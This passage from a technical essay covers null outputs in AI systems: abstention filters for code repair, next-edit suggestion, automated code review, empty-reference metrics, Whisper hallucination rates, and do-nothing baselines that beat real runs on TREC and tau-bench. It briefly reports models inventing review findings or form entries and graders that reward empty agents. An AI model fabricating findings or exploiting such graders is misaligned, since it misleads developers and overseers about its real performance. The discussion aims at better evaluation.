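Bug trackers are another source of examples. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (2026) identifies 8,289 reports that the makers of the Brave browser had labeled invalid, for instance because the fault was not in the browser. The correct patch for these reports is usually empty, but the user may still need an explanation or a different setting.

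### Withholding doubtful repairs

Google has tested a system that shows developers fewer bad patches. It puts one filter before the repair agent and another after it (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025, *Abstain and Validate*).

The first filter gives a language model the bug report and some guidelines on what makes a bug easy to fix. The model answers "success" or "failure", and the repair agent runs only if the probability of "success" is at least 50%. The second filter discards patches that break the build or fail existing tests. A language model then describes what a correct fix should do, and a second model call compares the patch with that description and gives a confidence score.

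| Filters | Bugs remaining | Chance that a patch works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| First filter | 39 | 21% |
| Both, accepting every patch judged correct | 33 | 29% |
| Both, with the strictest cutoff | 12 | 53% |

Without the filters, developers would see about 20 good patches and 154 bad ones if the system showed one patch per bug. With the strictest filters, they would see about six of each, which saves a lot of reviewing but discards most of the good patches. The first filter alone kept only about 17 of the 47 bugs that the agent could fix within 20 attempts.

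Cambronero and colleagues assume that each bug is already known to need a code change, so neither abstention filter is meant to detect a stale report. A separate check would have to do that first. *IssueLighter* (2026) describes an agent that judges whether a bug report is valid, but if the report doesn't specify a version, the agent examines the code as it was just before the report was filed. A report of a bug that developers fixed later would still count as valid, so a check for stale reports needs to run on the current code.

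### Editors that suggest the next change

The same decision comes up far more often in code editors that predict a programmer's next edit. Cursor trains its model with a reward that favors showing nothing when the programmer is unlikely to accept a suggestion. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, started with the training labels.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *NES*, recorded programmers' edits and used a language model to judge whether each one followed from the edits before it. They used the edits that did as training targets and replaced the others with "keep", meaning that the system should suggest nothing. Programmers often finish one task and start an unrelated one, and training on those edits would teach the system to make random suggestions.

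These relabeled examples are closer to abstention than to null examples, since the programmer did go on to edit something. The researchers varied their share of the training data from 10% to 60%:

| Share of "keep" examples | Edits predicted exactly | Correctly suggested no edit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.1% | 89.1% |
| 20% | 20.9% | 91.4% |
| 40% | 20.3% | 93.5% |
| 60% | 17.3% | 96.5% |

They chose 20%. Claude 4, which had none of this training, correctly suggested no edit only 14.7% of the time.

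Reinforcement learning then made the models less likely to suggest nothing. For the model that predicts where the next edit will be, correct predictions rose from 72.6% to 75.6%, but correct "keep" decisions fell from 89.4% to 81.6%. On 1,000 cases, half needing a suggestion and half not, that is 15 more correct suggestions and 39 more unwanted ones. Chen and colleagues accepted this because they consider a missed suggestion worse than an unwanted one. By Cursor's simplified rewards, the change would be slightly worthwhile if programmers accept the correct suggestions, but not if "keep" were the right answer much more than half the time.

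A system may have to make a prediction before it can decide whether to show it. *Edit Recommendation* (2026), which predicts what a user will ask a chatbot to change next, uses a second model to decide whether to display the predicted requests. The conversation alone did not contain enough information for that decision, so the second model also takes the predicted requests as input. The system therefore spends compute on every prediction, including those it hides.

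### Code reviews with no findings

An automated reviewer should report nothing when the code has no faults worth mentioning. If told only to list problems, it may invent some, just as models made up entries when a form had required fields.

*TestJack* (2026) includes instructions for a reviewer that examines patches written by AI models. For every problem it reports, the reviewer must write a test that demonstrates the fault in the patched code and establish that the expected behavior is correct, for example by running the test on a trusted version. A finding without such a test becomes an informational note. If the reviewer finds no problems, it must say so explicitly and give the verdict "sound" or "sound, low quality".

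Requiring a test makes it harder to invent a serious fault. But real faults that are hard to trigger, such as errors that occur only when two operations happen at the same moment, could then appear only as notes, and developers who read only the serious findings would miss them.

False findings are hard to measure because even well-maintained code can contain bugs nobody has noticed. *PROBE: Frontier Coding Agents Find Different Bugs Than Maintainers Fix* (2026) found the mismatch stated in its title. A reviewer that reports an unlisted bug may therefore be right, and code with no listed bugs is not necessarily a null example. Unless someone first checks the reviewer's reports, developers who train it to stay silent on such code could be teaching it to overlook real bugs.

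## How should empty outputs be evaluated?

Even when there is no doubt that the correct output is nothing, many standard scores either have no value or are easy to misread.

### Scores that divide by zero

Word error rate divides the number of errors by the number of words in the correct transcript, so it is undefined for a clip with no speech. A recognizer that writes "thanks for watching" over such a clip scores 3/0, and one that correctly writes nothing scores 0/0. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested Whisper on city noises. They used the standard fix of measuring the share of clips that produce any text.

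Developers can also avoid the problem by adding up the errors over the whole test set before dividing. Suppose the set has nine clips of ten words each and one silent clip. A recognizer that gets every spoken word right but writes "thanks for watching" over the silence has a word error rate of 3/90, or 3.3%. That looks like a small weakness in transcribing speech, but all three errors come from the only silent clip.

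The combined number can hide a lot, as a test on TED talks shows. *AURA* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on 1,469 segments of recorded talks, including the 314 (21%) with an empty reference transcript. Evaluators normally discard such segments.

| Word error rate | Segments with speech | All segments |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.8% | 12.4% |
| After fine-tuning all weights | 3.4% | 8.2% |

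Segments with an empty reference add errors to the total but no reference words. About 69% of the original model's errors must therefore be words it wrote in those segments. Fine-tuning lowered the overall rate by 4.2 points but the rate on speech by only 0.4 points. Someone who saw only the overall rate might think the model had become much better at transcribing speech. Discarding the empty references, however, would hide most of the change. Evaluators should also listen to a sample of these segments, because a blank reference can mean that nobody transcribed the speech.

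Search scores have a similar problem. *Normalized discounted cumulative gain* (nDCG) gives each relevant document a credit that shrinks with its rank *i*, and divides the total by the highest total that any ranking could reach:

nDCG = [sum of gain*ᵢ* / log₂(*i* + 1)] ÷ [the same sum for the best possible ranking]

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) divides a ranking's discounted sum of relevance scores by the same sum for the best possible ranking. If the only relevant document is in second place, it adds 1/log₂3, or 0.63, to the first sum. In first place it would add 1, so the nDCG is 0.63. If no document is relevant, both sums are zero and the score is 0/0. Evaluators often drop these queries, which removes every case where the correct result set is empty. The usual fix is to keep them and score an empty list as 1 and any other list as 0.

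The F1 score compares two sets, such as the faults a system reports and the faults a network really has. It equals 2*T*/(2*T* + *F* + *M*), where *T* is the number of correct items, *F* the number of false ones and *M* the number missed. If the network is healthy and the system reports no faults, all three are zero.

Suppose a test has ten networks, five with one fault each and five with none. A careful system finds all five faults and reports nothing else. A careless one also finds all five, but invents a fault in each healthy network. Their average scores depend on what the evaluator does with the healthy networks:

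| Rule | Careful system | Careless system |
|---|---|---|
| Two empty sets score 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Two empty sets score 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Drop the healthy networks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add up *T*, *F* and *M* over all networks first | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The second and third rules give the two systems the same score, so neither rule can show that one system invents faults. The first rule is the usual fix, but it penalizes one invented fault in a healthy network as heavily as ten, which may be too strict where each extra item does separate harm.

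### Why published rates for Whisper disagree

Counting false outputs avoids dividing by zero, but the results can still differ widely. Researchers have reported that Whisper large-v3 produces text for 40.3%, 76.08% and 99.97% of recordings without speech. They used different recordings, rules for discarding text and definitions of text.

| Study | Recordings | Filter | What counts as a false output | Rate |
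|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | Apparently none | Any text | 99.97% |
| Shankar and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | None | Any text | 98.00% |
| Shankar and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | None | Text left after normalization | 89.18% |
| Aparin and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | No-speech probability and confidence in the text | Any clip that passes the filter | 95.2% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | UrbanSound8K | No-speech probability | Any text left after the filter | 76.08% |
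| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | ESC-50 | No-speech probability | Any text left after the filter | 44.25% |
| Barański and colleagues | Mostly AudioSet | Whisper's default settings | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |

The effect of the counting rule is the easiest to isolate because Shankar and colleagues applied two rules to the same outputs. Ignoring text that disappears in normalization, such as a lone punctuation mark, lowered the rate by 8.8 points. The size of the effect depends on the type of sound. In Zolkepli's tests, large-v3 produced some output for every clip without speech, but counting only words lowered the rate by 3 points for music and 38 points for room noise.

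The effect of the filter is less clear. On UrbanSound8K, when any text counts, the rate is 98% to 99.97% without a filter and 76.08% with the one Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used. That suggests the filter removes text from more than a fifth of the clips. But when Aparin and colleagues applied a filter to the same collection, 95.2% of the clips passed it.

A likely reason is that the two filters are different. Aparin and colleagues used both conditions of Whisper's default filter, which keeps any text that the model was confident in. The procedure that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala describe has only the no-speech condition, so it discards more. The 19-point gap would then consist of clips that Whisper identified as silent but for which it also wrote text with high confidence. Confirming this would require counting these clips. Another difference is that Aparin and colleagues counted every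 clip that passed the filter, without checking whether Whisper had written any text for it.

The rate also depends on the threshold. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's average rate for the medium-sized Whisper was 42.75% at a threshold of 0.7, more than three times the rate at 0.4.

The remaining gap, from 76.08% to 40.3%, probably comes mostly from differences in the recordings. Barański and colleagues took only 3% of their files from UrbanSound8K and 84% from AudioSet. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's own rate was 32 points lower on ESC-50 than on UrbanSound8K, so changing the collection can have an effect of about this size. The stricter counting rule would lower the rate further.

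Clip length may also contribute. AudioSet clips usually last ten seconds, longer than those in UrbanSound8K, and Barański and colleagues found far fewer false outputs at ten seconds than at one. However, false outputs are not always rare at ten seconds, since Whisper wrote text for about 41% of ordinary ten-second AudioSet clips in another of their tests.

One researcher could settle most of this by running Whisper once on the 8,732 clips of UrbanSound8K and saving each clip's text, no-speech probability and average log-probability. Anyone could then apply all the rules to the same outputs.

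Comparing a new method with a published rate from another study can be misleading. Shankar and colleagues' method, AURA, makes small learned changes to the results of Whisper's attention heads. After five passes through the training data, it had a false output rate of 4.39%, which looks far better than the 15.51% that Wang and colleagues reported for retraining three heads. But when Shankar and colleagues retrained three heads themselves, chosen by the same kind of search, they got 2.10% in the same test as AURA. That was better than AURA after five passes and similar to its 1.94% after 15. It is unknown why the retrained heads did so much better than in Wang and colleagues' study.

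### When doing nothing earns a good score

A system that always returns the null output is useless, but it can rank above many real systems. This happened at TREC, a series of shared tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs for search systems.

*Overview of the TREC 2016 Real-Time Summarization Track* (Lin, Roegiest and colleagues, 2016) describes a test in which systems monitored Twitter for ten days and sent users posts about topics they followed. Assessors judged the posts for 56 topics. Some days had no relevant posts about a topic, and the organizers called these "silent days".

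The main score for push notifications gave a system 1 on a silent day if it sent nothing and 0 if it sent anything. On any other day, the score was the average value of the posts the system sent, with a highly relevant post worth 1, a relevant one 0.5, and an irrelevant or repeated one 0. A system that sent nothing on such a day got 0.

An empty run, which never sends anything, scored 0.2339. Fifty-six topics over ten days give 560 daily scores, so 131 of them must have been for silent days. The empty run beat 25 of the 41 submitted runs. In a second task, where systems compiled daily email digests and the organizers used the repaired version of nDCG, the empty run beat 30 of 40 runs.

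Splitting the scores by type of day shows how much depended on silence:

| | Total score | From silent days | From other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run overall | 0.2698 | 0.2215 | 0.0483 |
| Empty run | 0.2339 | 0.2339 | 0 |
| Best run on days with relevant posts | 0.0915 | 0.0321 | 0.0594 |

The best run overall stayed silent on about 124 of the 131 silent days. The run that did best on the other days stayed silent on only about 18 of the 131 silent days and ranked 36th out of 41 overall.

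The organizers also reported a version of the score that gives every system 0 on silent days. In that version the empty run scores 0, but systems get no credit for recognizing a silent day and no penalty for sending useless posts on one. The first version can make a system that never sends anything look good. Publishing the two versions in separate columns avoids having to choose between them.

The empty run also beat all 41 other runs on a third score, so its high rank was not just a quirk of the first two. This score added up the value of the posts a run sent and subtracted a penalty for each irrelevant one. The empty run scored zero, while the others scored below zero at all three penalty settings. By that standard, every system sent too many irrelevant posts for the useful ones to make up for them. But people who want notifications would not choose a system that never sends any, so the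 empty run is a reference point rather than a serious competitor.

Participants can also take advantage of such scores. Hubert, Moreno and colleagues found weaknesses in the metrics of the 2016 and 2017 tests and exploited them in their official 2017 entry, which got good results.

Agent benchmarks can have the same problem. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates conversations between customers and a service agent that can look up and change records in a database. The grader compares the final state of the database with the correct one. When a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a nonrefundable ticket, the correct final state is the same as the starting state.

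An agent that returns only empty responses passes every task with an impossible request, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Impossible requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%, three points less than an agent that does nothing.

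The 35% is also a poor measure of how often the GPT-4o agent completed a possible request. If there were 100 airline tasks and the agent passed half of the 38 impossible ones, it would have completed 16 of the 62 possible ones, or 26%.

Unlike a silent clip, an impossible request still needs a reply, because the customer has to learn that the airline will not change the ticket. The agent should abstain, which means leaving the database alone and explaining why. A grader that also checked for the explanation would fail the silent agent. Zhu and colleagues found a similar flaw in WebArena, which tests agents on websites. The language model that grades some of its unanswerable tasks accepts an empty reply.

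When the correct output really is nothing, a better grader can't remove the do-nothing baseline, because an empty output deserves full marks. Evaluators can instead report how far a system has moved from that baseline towards a perfect score:

(score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

For the GPT-4o agent, this is (0.35 − 0.38)/0.62, or about −0.05. A negative value means that the system did worse than doing nothing.

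### How often is a null output right?

Developers also need to know how far they can trust a null output when they see one. That depends on the base rate of empty cases. Take an imaginary recognizer with a false output rate of 10% and a false silence rate of 4%, and assume that it transcribes speech correctly whenever it writes anything. Out of 1,000 clips, it would do as follows:

| | 5% of clips are silent | 50% of clips are silent |
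|---|---|---|
| Correct empty transcripts | 45 | 450 |
| False silences | 38 | 20 |
| **Share of empty transcripts that are right** | **54%** | **96%** |
| False outputs | 5 | 50 |
| Correct transcripts of speech | 912 | 480 |
| **Share of written transcripts that are right** | **99.5%** | **91%** |
| Overall accuracy | 95.7% | 93.0% |

The recognizer and its two error rates are the same in both columns. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *u* the false output rate and *v* the false silence rate, the share of null outputs that are right is

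*b*(1 − *u*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *b*)*v*]

The reliability of an empty transcript depends on how many clips are silent. If a model returns empty transcripts for 4% of spoken clips, a developer who tests it on equal numbers of silent and spoken clips might trust empty transcripts enough to delete the recordings. In a dictation app where 5% of clips are silent, nearly half of those deletions would destroy real speech. For empty transcripts to be as reliable in the app as in the test, the 4% error rate would have to fall to about 0.2%.

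Overall accuracy would not warn the developer, because it is slightly higher in the app than in the test.

### What 42 silent clips can show

Zolkepli's best model wrote words for only one of 42 clips of room noise, or 2.4%, compared with 26 for the original Whisper. With so few clips, the true rates could be quite different. For an observed rate *p* in *n* independent clips, a common 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

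[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

This gives 0.4% to 12.3% for the best model and 47% to 75% for the original. The improvement is clearly real, but the best model might still write words for up to about one in eight silent clips.

Even a perfect result on 42 clips would leave a lot of doubt about a model's true error rate. If a model produces false output on a fraction *r* of clips, its chance of getting *n* clips right in a row is (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*. A model with a rate of 6.9% would still have a 5% chance of getting all 42 right. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 clips without an error.

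These calculations also assume that the clips are independent, but Zolkepli made the 42 clips from six background noises, each at seven lengths. If length made no difference, there would in effect be only six clips, and a perfect result could not rule out a failure rate of 39%. The original Whisper failed on 26 clips, which is not a multiple of seven, so length must have mattered for at least one noise. The effective number of clips is therefore between six and 42. Recording more kinds of room would help more than adding lengths.

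A developer needs around 1,800 independent clips to measure a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point. If only 5% of real recordings are silent, finding that many silent clips by random sampling would take about 36,000 recordings. It takes less work to collect silent clips separately, measure each of the two error rates on its own set, and then apply the formula above with the real base rate.

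### A reporting protocol

1. Report the false output rate and the false silence rate separately, each with the number of cases and a confidence interval. A model that never writes anything has a perfect false output rate, which is why Zolkepli's benchmark also tests whether models transcribe the same phrases when somebody says them.

2. Include matched pairs, in which a small change to the input decides whether nothing is correct. Report how often the system gets both versions right, as the paired accuracy in AgentAbstain does. Some pairs should have misleading surface clues, like the bugs in FixedBench that somebody had tried and failed to fix.

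3. Run two trivial systems through the same grader, one that always returns nothing and one that always returns something. Publish their scores next to the others. If the silent system passes a task that needs a reply, the grader has a bug.

4. State exactly what counts as an empty output. For speech, this means saying whether a lone full stop counts as text, which filter ran first and with what thresholds. For agents, it means saying whether a crash, a timeout or a silent stop counts as a null output. Publishing the raw outputs lets other people apply their own rule.

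5. Estimate the base rate from a random sample of real inputs, and report how often a null output would be right at that rate. If the base rate is uncertain, give the result for a low and a high estimate.

6. Test ordinary tasks before and after any change meant to reduce false outputs. Shankar and colleagues trained JoLA, a simpler relative of their method, for 15 and then 25 passes through recordings without speech. The extra training cut its false output rate from 2.01% to 0.97%, but raised its word error rate on clean audiobook speech from 4.11% to 15.21%. A developer who looked only at the first number would have chosen the worse model.
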